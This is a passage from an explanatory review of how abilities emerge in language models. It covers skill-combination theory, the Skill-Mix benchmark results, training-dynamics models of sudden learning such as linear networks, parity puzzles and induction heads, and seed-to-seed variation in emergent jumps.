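The most striking result is that halving the loss gives a larger model the same guarantee on pairs of skills that the smaller model had on single skills. Suppose the larger model fails 5% of texts instead of 10%. If the texts are joined at random into pairs, and a pair counts as failed when the model fails either text, at most 10% of the pairs fail, the same share as for single texts in the smaller model. Each pair of texts uses 2k skills, which can be grouped at random into k pairs. Treating each pair of skills as one skill puts the same numbers into the theorem as before. For at least 80% of skill pairs, the larger model therefore fails at most 24% of the text pairs that use them.

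Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and halving it once more extends it to sets of eight, as long as each text uses at least that many skills. In the talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) summed this up by saying that a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

Under the Chinchilla formula, the excess entropy in that summary halves only if parameters and data both grow tenfold, which takes about a hundred times as much computation. Starting from Chinchilla, increasing the parameters tenfold with the same data would cut it by only 18%. The summary is easy to misread, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes the increase as tenfold in parameters, while Quanta Magazine describes it as tenfold in parameters or data.

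The number of skill combinations soon exceeds what a model could have seen in training. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10^14 sets of four. A training corpus of 10^11 texts, each using eight skills, contains at most 70 sets of four per text, or 7 × 10^12 in total, which is less than 2% of the possible sets. If a model is competent on even 10% of the sets, it must have learned to handle most of those without seeing them. Arora and Goyal offer this as an answer to the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that a language model only recombines pieces of its training text without reference to meaning.

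In this argument, the new ability comes from the scaling law, which describes the loss on text that the model has not seen. If that text mixes skills at random, most of its combinations will be new, so a model with a low loss on it must already handle new combinations well. The graph theory then shows how evenly this success spreads over the skills. The scaling law is an observation, and it does not explain why training on some combinations should prepare a model for others. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this, describing the law as measuring a "powerful inductive bias", meaning a built-in tendency of trained models to generalise in useful ways.

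### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested in *Skill-Mix* (2023) whether models can combine skills on demand. They collected 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, illustrating every skill. The prompt defined each skill and gave an example, and the model could revise its first answer.

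GPT-4 marked the answers, and the researchers did spot checks. An answer earned full marks if it showed every skill, kept to the topic and the length limit, and made sense. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. The table gives the percentage of combinations with full marks. The last row is for a stricter version, which left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name.

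| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

The larger LLaMA-2 models combine skills better than the smallest one, as the theory suggests, although most of their scores are too close to zero to show much. Counting only full marks is a threshold metric, and giving partial credit shrinks the gaps between models. When asked to combine four skills, the largest LLaMA-2 model never got full marks, but it scored 44% when markers counted the fraction of skills it showed, compared with 88% for GPT-4.

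These results do not test the predicted doubling. LLaMA-2's three sizes were trained on the same amount of data, so the theory predicts less than a doubling between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The theory also covers answering questions about existing text, whereas Skill-Mix tests the writing of new text, which Arora and Goyal leave to future work. Comparing model families does not test the prediction any better, since Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Xwin, with 70 billion.

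Yu and colleagues used the strict version to check whether GPT-4 could have been copying. From the frequency of the skills and topics in RedPajama, a public training corpus, they calculated that at most 7% of the combinations of five skills and a topic would appear in it, and at most 0.1% of those with six skills. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the combinations with five skills and 8% of those with six, so some of its successes with five skills and nearly all of those with six should have been new.

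The estimate for five skills is fragile because it assumes that skills appear independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs, and because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) puts the five-skill figure at 11% for a corpus of two trillion tokens, almost the same as GPT-4's score. The evidence from six skills has a far larger margin, although it comes from only a few successful texts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that the method was the most rigorous he had seen for showing that GPT-4 was more than a stochastic parrot.

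### Training models to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues found that a little extra training can greatly change a model's ability to combine skills, which should not happen if that ability depends mainly on excess entropy. They fine-tuned two small models on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4 that illustrated one, two or three skills. The texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, which the texts had shown only one at a time.

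For LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, the rate of full marks for combining three of these held-out skills rose from 4% to 37%. For combining four, more than any fine-tuning text contained, it rose from 1% to 9%. Fine-tuning only on single skills raised the model's score on one skill from 46% to 87%, but left its score on three at 5%. Fine-tuning on combinations had therefore taught the model something about combining skills beyond the skills themselves, which the researchers call a "meta-skill".

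Zhao and colleagues, who include Goyal and Arora, say that these findings lie beyond the 2023 theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training text. The findings don't contradict the theory, because it gives lower bounds that a model can exceed. But they weaken the case for scale as the explanation. Over all 101 skills, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model got full marks on 33% of three-skill combinations, while the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 got full marks on 1% under similar marking. The experiment had no repeats with different seeds, and GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and marked the answers. The pattern was the same when Claude 3 Opus marked the answers instead.

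Since 2025, most work on the question has used reinforcement learning, and the results look inconsistent at first. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models to nest text-editing operations that the models could already perform separately. *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, found that a model rewarded for solving two kinds of maths problem separately got much better at each but gained little on problems that combined the two. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two algebra problems to chains of three to five, but only if its earlier training had included some chains of two. Otherwise the model did not improve, even though it could solve the individual problems.

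He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly kept or improved performance on single operations, while training on single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest on a task that required merging separate branches of a calculation. All the models were nearly perfect on the individual operations in this task, but as the task got longer, the performance of those trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole task.

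Part of the reason is that a single mistake can ruin a long sequence. He, Li and colleagues add that long sequences lead to intermediate states that practice on single operations never covers.

Training on examples of combination seems to help at every model size tested. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the original, unlinked problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%.

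Most of this fits Arora and Goyal's assumption that ordinary text mixes several skills. Their theory gives no reason to expect a model to combine skills if each of its training examples used only one. However, the theory does not easily explain differences between combinations of the same number of skills, because its graph records which skills a text needs but not how they fit together.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) shows how much the arrangement matters. In its task, Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that uses each number once and equals a target. With 3, 5, 6 and a target of 21, one answer is 3 × 5 + 6. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, the models could also solve many with five or six. One model also learned a family of expression shapes, starting with A/B + C, that the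 researchers had removed from its training puzzles.

Every four-number expression uses three operations, but some arrangements were much harder than others. When the final operation was a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time if each side had two numbers, 77% if the left side had three, and 61% if the right side had three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that the last form is hardest because the model has to commit to the division before working out the complicated part that follows. The difference was smaller in larger models.

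They also found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, led the model to learn abilities in a different order on the same task. This is a problem for any theory that leaves out training. If the order in which abilities appear depends on the training method, the structure of the task alone cannot explain it.

Strong models still lose accuracy when they have to switch between skills. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built tasks of 2 to 10 linked steps from 558 skills in nine domains, with consecutive steps always from different domains. Compared with multi-step questions that used one skill throughout, accuracy on these tasks fell from 73% to 68% for GPT-5.5, from 82% to 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 28% to 16% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Models often kept using the previous step's skill. The hardest switch was from planning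 to extracting information, and how hard a domain was to switch into or out of had little to do with how hard it was on its own. Random sets of interchangeable skills would not produce this pattern.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

Sébastien Bubeck, then a mathematician at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that the theory's assumptions "are not crazy by any means". They are plausible, but they remain largely untested. No one has built the graph for a real corpus or measured whether loss on comprehension questions follows excess entropy. Excess entropy cannot be calculated from text alone, because it depends on how predictable each word is to people.

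Random mixing is the assumption most likely to fail. In real writing, skills come in groups, so a text that needs calculus almost certainly needs algebra too. Arora and Goyal allow for this by dividing text into clusters, such as science or finance, and assuming random mixing only within each cluster. The overall loss is a weighted average over the clusters, so a model that fails 10% of all texts might be failing every text in a cluster that makes up 10% of the corpus. Arora and Goyal say that their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster, and so cannot predict when the skills in that cluster will emerge.

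This prevents the theory from explaining the best-known jumps. Sums are a tiny part of GPT-3's training text, so its average loss gave little indication of when it would learn three-digit addition. The prediction that common skills come before rare ones describes a tendency and doesn't specify when a model will learn a particular skill.

The theory also assumes that only a model's loss matters. Arora and Goyal admit in a footnote that models with the same loss can differ somewhat in ability, and the reasoning experiments by Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the difference can be important. The loss alone does not yet seem enough to predict how a language model will behave, in the way that temperature and pressure are enough for a gas.

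### Difficult or impossible

Arora and Goyal write that a mechanistic explanation through gradient-based training "seems difficult". They are judging what mathematicians can do at present, and they do not prove that such an explanation is impossible. Such a proof would be hard to construct, because the data, the architecture, the seed and the training rule together determine what a model learns, and so contain all the information needed to explain its abilities. We don't yet know whether anyone can turn that information into an explanation short enough to understand.

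The word "solely" in the paper's opening claim matters too, because a theory of training would still need some account of what counts as a skill, and the paper offers one candidate. But the paper's theory depends on a scaling law that gradient-based training produces and that the paper does not derive. Deriving this scaling law from the mathematics of training, separately for arithmetic, law and everyday conversation, would fill the largest gap in the argument.

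In an earlier talk, *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, Arora gave the training process a larger role, arguing that the value of the loss does not fully capture important things that happen along the path of gradient descent. This call for more analysis of training is in some tension with a theory that uses only the loss. Other theorists think a mathematical theory of the training path is within reach, and they already have one for some simple networks.

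## The view that analysing gradient training can explain emergence

Theorists can already solve the equations that describe training for some simple networks, and in some solutions the network learns suddenly without any sudden cause. Many of them expect this approach to eventually explain abilities in much larger networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a broad case for this optimism in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

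Proponents of this view point out that developers know the equations of training exactly, because they choose the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule that updates the parameters, whereas a biologist has to infer the laws that govern a cell from observations. Researchers can also record every parameter and gradient during a run. A theory is still difficult to develop because the equations link billions of parameters nonlinearly and the training data have no simple description.

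### What a theory of training could offer

Simon and colleagues want a "learning mechanics" that predicts a few aggregate quantities, such as the loss. They consider following the parameters of a large model one by one all but hopeless.

One result of this kind already helps developers. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. An analysis of infinitely wide networks showed how to rescale the starting parameters and the learning rate so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Developers can now tune a small model and reuse the setting in a large one. The result shows that calculations about idealised networks can hold for real ones, though it doesn't predict when a model will learn to add.

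Some sceptics say that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that theorists can now test ideas quickly by experiment, and that other sciences also took decades. Some critics want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues answer that both are needed. Others say that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour. In response, Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics, the study of internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of abilities and goals to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. In April 2026, they also thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning.

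They concede that building up to large language models will be a "heavy lift", and for now they hope for useful theories of separate parts. They also concede that they have no unified framework for networks that are nonlinear in both their parameters and their data, and that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. They accept that a theory at this level could not answer questions about meaning on its own, which leaves open Arora and Goyal's problem of how to define a skill.

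### A plateau from smooth equations

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the best-known solvable case. It studies linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently.

The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by w₁ and the second multiplies the result by w₂, so the output is w₁w₂x. Suppose the correct output is sx, where s is the strength of the relationship to be learned. If x² averages 1, the loss is (s − w₁w₂)²/2. With very small training steps, the gradient rule becomes

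dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)/τ  and  dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)/τ

where τ sets the unit of time. Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, so when both are small, both barely move.

Let a stand for the product w₁w₂, which is how much of the relationship the network has learned. The product rule gives

da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)/τ

If the two weights start equal and positive, they stay equal, and w₁² and w₂² both equal a. Therefore

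da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. Separating the variables and integrating gives the full solution, where a₀ is the starting value:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) × e^(−2st/τ))

The network reaches half of full strength at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). For a starting value a₀ of 0.001, that is about 3.5τ when s is 1 and about 6.2τ when s is 0.5. The table shows how much of each relationship the network has learned at different times.

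| Time, in units of τ | Learned when s = 1 | Learned when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 75% | 10% |
| 6 | 99% | 45% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |

A network with many inputs and outputs can learn several such relationships. Saxe and colleagues showed that the task then splits into components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. Each component follows its own copy of the equation, and the network learns the strongest ones first. The exact result requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights that are aligned with the components and balanced between the layers. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights followed the solution closely, and networks with a simple nonlinearity learned in similar stages.

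The rise from 10% to 90% takes (τ/2s) × ln 81, or 2.2τ when s is 1, regardless of the starting value a₀. Reducing a₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 lengthens the plateau, delaying the halfway point from 3.5τ to 6.9τ, but the rise still takes 2.2τ.

The scoring does not create this plateau. The loss is a continuous metric, and when the network has learned 1% of a component, the loss from that component has fallen by only 2%. The equation has no critical moment, so a physicist would call the rise a crossover. But the rise gets sharper relative to the wait as a₀ shrinks. It lasts 64% as long as the time to the halfway point when a₀ is 10⁻³, 32% as long when a₀ is 10⁻⁶, and 16% as long when a₀ is 10⁻¹². If we measure time relative to the wait, the curve approaches a true jump as a₀ approaches zero. The experiments on phase transitions in language models have not demonstrated this kind of sharpening,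 although here it depends on the starting value and not on the size of the model.

A single layer behaves differently. With one weight θ in place of the product, the rule is dθ/dt = (s − θ)/τ, so θ grows fastest at the start. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that the delay comes from feedback between layers, in which the size of each layer controls how fast the other can change. They present this as a reply to Arora and Goyal, and argue that theorists should work out what layered structure alone can explain before turning to more complicated features of networks.

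Even in the simplest case, the two-weight network, layers make a plateau possible but do not guarantee one, because the feedback needs suitable initial weights. The difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training. If w₁ starts at 3 and w₂ near zero, the factor w₁² + w₂² is already about 9, and learning begins at once.

### Hidden progress on a hard puzzle

Linear networks can learn only linear relationships. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a task about as far from linear as possible. The network receives a string of n random bits and must output whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd or even. The input doesn't indicate which k bits count.

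With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Someone who has found two of the three relevant bits still can't do better than chance, because the third flips the answer half the time, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether a guess is partly right. Ordinary gradient-based training still solved small versions of the puzzle, with up to 30 bits and k up to 4. The experiments covered two-layer networks, single neurons with unusual response curves, transformers and networks that multiply several sums together. Each kind succeeded in at least 5 of 25 trials for some learning rate, though transformers and the smallest two-layer networks needed larger batches. In almost all of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

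Two findings by Barak and colleagues suggest that training does not find the answer by random search. First, they saw no very early successes in a million training runs. In a random search where every guess has the same chance, the first success is more likely to come at the very start than at any later point. Second, the time to a solution depended strongly on the network's starting parameters and much less on the order of the examples.

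Their alternative is that the gradient contains a faint trace of the right bits from the first step. They work this out for a single neuron that weights every bit equally at the start. With 51 bits, their formula gives these average gradients:

| Relevant bits (k) | Gradient for a relevant bit | Gradient for an irrelevant bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.00007 |

Noise easily hides the signal. Detecting an average of 0.001 among random contributions of up to 1 per example takes roughly a million examples. Training accumulates the signal over many steps, and the relevant weights slowly grow larger than the others. The researchers recorded the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and it grew steadily while the loss and accuracy were still flat.

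They proved two results about this process, and only one concerns the plateau. The other is that training a fairly ordinary two-layer network finds the solution if each batch contains on the order of n^k examples. With batches that large, the right bits stand out after a single step, so there is no plateau to explain.

The plateau theorem applies to an idealised network. It divides the bits into k groups, each with exactly one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of every group, and multiplies the sums. All the weights start at 1. On average, the irrelevant weights don't move, and each relevant weight w grows in proportion to the product of the other k − 1:

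dw/dt = w^(k−1)

The relevant bit in a group of m bits has to outweigh the combined noise of the others, which is roughly √m. Solving the equation shows that w reaches √m after a fraction 1 − m^(1−k/2) of the total learning time. With 400 bits in four groups of 100, that is 99%. The full theorem has the same form and proves that the network's error stays at 49% or more for at least about this fraction of the time. The improvement therefore looks more abrupt when the groups are larger.

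Most of the experiments used networks that the plateau theorem doesn't cover. Wide two-layer networks with a polynomial response curve had no plateau, and their error started to fall immediately. Learning times also grew faster on larger puzzles than results on small ones had suggested. The strongest conclusion is therefore that a flat curve doesn't show that the network has stopped learning, because it can make steady progress that neither accuracy nor loss reveals.

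### Many skills and one smooth loss

A language model learns many things at once, and its overall loss falls smoothly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) connects the two by giving a network several bit puzzles, each with its own set of relevant bits. Extra input bits indicate which puzzle to solve. The kth most common puzzle appears in the training data with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

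Their solvable model treats each puzzle as a skill and gives the network a ready-made function that computes the right answer. The network only has to learn how strongly to use that function, and this strength is a product of two weights. It therefore follows the same equation as the linear network, except that the speed of learning is proportional to the skill's frequency, so a skill that appears one tenth as often takes ten times as long to emerge.

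Real networks have to learn how to solve each puzzle. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer network on a single skill and used the result to set one number for each resource: a slowdown factor for training time, 800 examples of a skill for data, and four hidden neurons for network size. They then predicted how a network would learn five skills, with α set to 0.6 (see table).

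| Skill | Share of the data | Time to emerge, relative to skill 1 | Total examples needed | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

The two-layer network broadly followed these predictions over at least ten runs, but it took longer than predicted to perfect each skill, and its skills jumped more sharply than predicted as the amount of data increased. A transformer trained on similar puzzles also acquired the skills at times that matched the predicted power law. The researchers did not repeat the data and size tests on the transformer.

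With many skills, the same model produces a scaling law. The network learns each skill in a jump, but the total loss falls smoothly because it combines thousands of small jumps. By training time T, the network has learned roughly the K most frequent skills, where K^(α+1) is proportional to T. The remaining loss comes from the rarer skills, whose combined frequency is proportional to K^(−α), so the loss falls as T^(−α/(α+1)). If the limit is the number of parameters N instead of training time, K is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^(−α).

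This partly fills the largest gap in Arora and Goyal's theory, which is that it takes the scaling law as given. But the power law in the loss comes from a power law that Nam and colleagues built into the data. They also chose skills that never overlap, because each example calls for exactly one. They acknowledge that their model leaves out complex interactions between skills, which seem to account for most of the difficulty in language.

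The prediction that a skill's delay is proportional to its rarity also depends on the training rule. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a pair of bit puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. They used Adam, a popular variant of gradient training that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer puzzle as the common one. Its performance on the rarer puzzle started to improve rapidly just as it finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

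To explain it, they use a simplified model in which skills are independent directions in parameter space. Under plain gradient descent, a common skill and a rarer one don't interfere, and the rarer one is learned more slowly in proportion to its rarity. An extreme relative of Adam keeps only the sign of each parameter's gradient. The common skill has the larger gradient, so it determines nearly all the signs, and the rarer skill makes little progress until the common one is almost fully learned. After that, skills progress at the same speed regardless of rarity. In this model, Adam falls between plain gradient descent and the sign-only method.

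This delay comes from competition between skills for control of each training step. It can't come from multiplying layers, because the simplified model has none. So even in toy models, a flat line followed by a steep rise can have at least two causes, and we can't tell from the shape of the curve which one produced it.

### How long an induction head takes to form

Induction heads offer a better test, because they form abruptly in real language models and researchers know roughly how they work. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small transformer that learns to use an induction head. The model is given N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to output the matching label. The items and labels are random vectors, so memorising them doesn't help.

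The transformer has two attention layers and an output layer. Its number of parameters grows without limit as the vectors get longer. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes only 19 independent quantities if all parameters start at zero, the data have no preferred direction and each step uses the average gradient over all possible examples. In experiments, only three of the 19 became large, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly faster.

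They then solved for the order in which the three quantities grow:

1. The output layer learns to copy labels. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the context, so its output is an average that contains the correct label with a weight of about 1/N. That is enough of a signal to learn from, and this step takes a time proportional to N.
2. The second attention layer learns to find the label whose stored item matches the query. The first layer isn't trained yet, so each label carries only a faint trace of its item. The signal is now about 1/N², and the step takes a time proportional to N².
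3. The first attention layer learns to link each label to the item just before it. With the other two parts in place, the gradient is strong and this last part forms quickly.

The last part to form acts as the previous-token head, which the finished mechanism uses first. The total wait is proportional to N², where N is the number of pairs, so doubling N makes the wait about four times as long. Simulations with different values of N agreed with this. The proof of the timing makes further assumptions, including that only the three quantities can change and that the query always matches the last pair.

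Other theorists had shown that induction heads can form under training procedures that teach the layers in separate stages. The newer analysis covers training the whole network at once, which is closer to ordinary practice. It also makes precise the idea that an ability appears when its last part forms. Before the jump, the network learns the earlier parts, which reduce the loss only slightly until the last one forms.

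Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple formula based on batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form in language models. The formula is empirical rather than derived from the training equations, but it provides some support for the role of context length in the theory.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives evidence against a sudden external cause. It traced which training examples contributed most to the formation of induction heads and found them spread evenly over the run, although the heads formed abruptly. When the researchers inserted influential examples into the window where the heads emerged, those from any stage of training helped more than random ones. The heads also kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in that window. The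 data were much the same before and after the jump, as they are in the mathematical models.

### Jumps with model size

All of these theories explain jumps during training better than they explain jumps between finished models of different sizes. A theorist could connect the two by arguing that larger models learn faster, so more of them pass the jump before training stops. The evidence for this is mixed. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, wider networks solved the puzzle sooner, until extra width stopped making a difference. Induction heads are the sudden change in language models that theorists understand best, and Aoyama and colleagues found that model size doesn't affect when these heads form.

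Emergence can also come from added capacity. In Nam and colleagues' model, a network with fewer than 16 hidden neurons has none of the fifth skill, and one with 20 has all of it. This jump occurs because the model assigns neurons to the most common skills first. But the researchers built this order into the equations. Real networks have no such rule, and the ones they trained sometimes learned a rare skill in place of a more common one. They also switched to Adam for this experiment because small networks tended to get stuck without it.

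The analysis of gradient training does not yet explain the jump in three-digit addition between smaller and larger GPT-3 models. All eight models trained on the same amount of text, so a theory based only on the number of examples would predict the same result for each. An explanation would have to show either that the larger models learned addition faster or that the smaller ones had used up their capacity on more common material. Capacity can't be a fixed limit, since much smaller models can now do simple three-digit sums. It could still matter if those models saw more arithmetic in training and so learned addition before their capacity ran out.

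### From toy networks to a named ability

None of the theories described here uses the equations of training to derive a specific ability of a full language model, such as adding three-digit numbers or following instructions. The work on induction heads comes closest, because induction heads exist in real models. But its proof of when they form covers only a network that has three adjustable quantities and represents words as random vectors.

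In the formula for the linear network, the time of the jump depends on the strength s of the relationship in the data and on the starting value a₀, so predicting it requires knowing both. Theorists can choose these values in a toy problem, but for addition in GPT-3, nobody knows how to calculate either from the training text and the initial parameters, or whether addition is one skill or several. Nam and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring one skill and predicting the others, but that worked because all five puzzles were equally hard and differed only in frequency.

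The range of assumptions is also a problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that each theoretical approach reveals a genuine mechanism but adds its own modelling assumptions. Feedback between layers, a weak signal in the gradient, competition for each training step and limited capacity can all produce an abrupt rise. Bayesian theories that leave out the training path can predict one too. Reproducing the shape of a jump is therefore an easier test for a theory than predicting how the jump will move when researchers change something, as the induction-head theory does for context length.

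These results weaken the claim that gradient-based training is the wrong place to look for an explanation of emergence. They show that a single set of equations with a smooth rule can produce long plateaus, sudden improvements and a smooth total loss. Arora and Goyal's judgement that such an explanation "seems difficult" still holds for language models, but the difficulty now seems to come more from steps that haven't been worked out than from the lack of a central idea.

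Chance differences in a network's starting parameters can affect when a jump occurs. In the linear network, making the starting value 100 times smaller delays the jump by 2.3τ when s is 1. In the puzzle experiments, the starting parameters also affected when a network succeeded much more than the order of the data did. If developers stop training at a fixed time, one run of a design may have made the jump while another has not, and they can't predict which from the model's size alone.

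## Whether the jumps come at a fixed model size or by chance

Most graphs of emergence show one training run per model size, so a jump between neighbouring sizes might partly reflect a lucky run at the larger size or an unlucky one at the smaller. Repeated runs would help to separate these explanations, but researchers rarely repeat large runs. If an ability switches on at a critical size, all runs of that size should behave alike. If the jump comes from a threshold metric, the scores of repeated runs should form a single cluster on a continuous metric.

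### How chance can produce a jump

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues propose that each training run either learns a skill or fails to, and that the chance of learning it rises gradually with model size. Suppose a model scores 90 if it has learned the skill and 0 if it hasn't, and the chance of learning it at four sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The last column gives the chance that someone who trains one model per size sees only one jump, at that size.

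| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Mean score | Chance of a single jump here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 9 | – |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 27 | 15% |
| 3 | 60% | 90 | 54 | 34% |
| 4 | 90% | 90 | 81 | 23% |

The most common score at each model size jumps from 0 to 90 between the second and third sizes, while the mean rises steadily. Of graphs with one run per size, 71% show a single clean jump, but the position of that jump depends partly on chance. Another 25% drop somewhere because a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

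Some published curves go up and down like this, including several from BIG-bench. On three-digit addition, however, the six smallest GPT-3 models fail and the two largest improve. If size had no effect and every run had an even chance of success, eight runs arranged in order of size would show a single switch from failure to success only 7 times in 256. Chance can therefore change the size at which a jump appears, but size must still affect the odds of success.

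### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than any in the training data. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and writes out the sequence from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. In the addition task, the training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40. The researchers trained models from 250 random seeds at every size for counting and 200 for addition, varying the number of layers and their width separately.

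At many sizes, the addition scores split into a low cluster and a high one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. When the researchers followed one seed number from size to size, some seeds gave a sharp jump and others gave nearly a straight line. These differences can't be attributed to the seeds themselves, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws.

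Models did need a minimum size to succeed, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* calls the minimum capacity. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or, in six-layer models, two attention heads per layer. On the counting task, one-layer models failed at every width on sequences longer than those they had trained on, although they were almost perfect at the trained lengths. The minimum capacity is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a graph with one run per size will tend to put the threshold too high. The paper concludes that a single model can't be trusted to show what its size is capable of.

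A larger model isn't always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, widening the four-layer models first lowered their average accuracy and then raised it. The successful runs kept improving as the models got wider, but the share of runs that succeeded fell before it rose again.

Scoring whole answers could create two clusters by itself. If runs vary in per-token accuracy from 90% to 99.9%, their accuracy on 40-token answers varies from about 1% to 96%, and few runs may land in between. To rule this out, the researchers used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The addition runs still formed two clusters. In counting, the failing runs were more spread out.

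### Restarting part of a language model

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead took models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per mixture for the version with 0.5 billion parameters.

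When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer. When the share was 10%, the runs split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or above. When it was above 20%, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so consistently at a 10% share.

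The clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the answers, and at the 10% mixture a statistical test rejected a single cluster. But the models' training loss formed one smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, so runs with almost the same training loss can end up on opposite sides of a jump. This is a problem for Du and colleagues, who define emergence by training loss, and for Arora and Goyal, whose theory uses no other information about the model. Du's models of three sizes followed a single curve, but repeated runs at each size might have shown more scatter.

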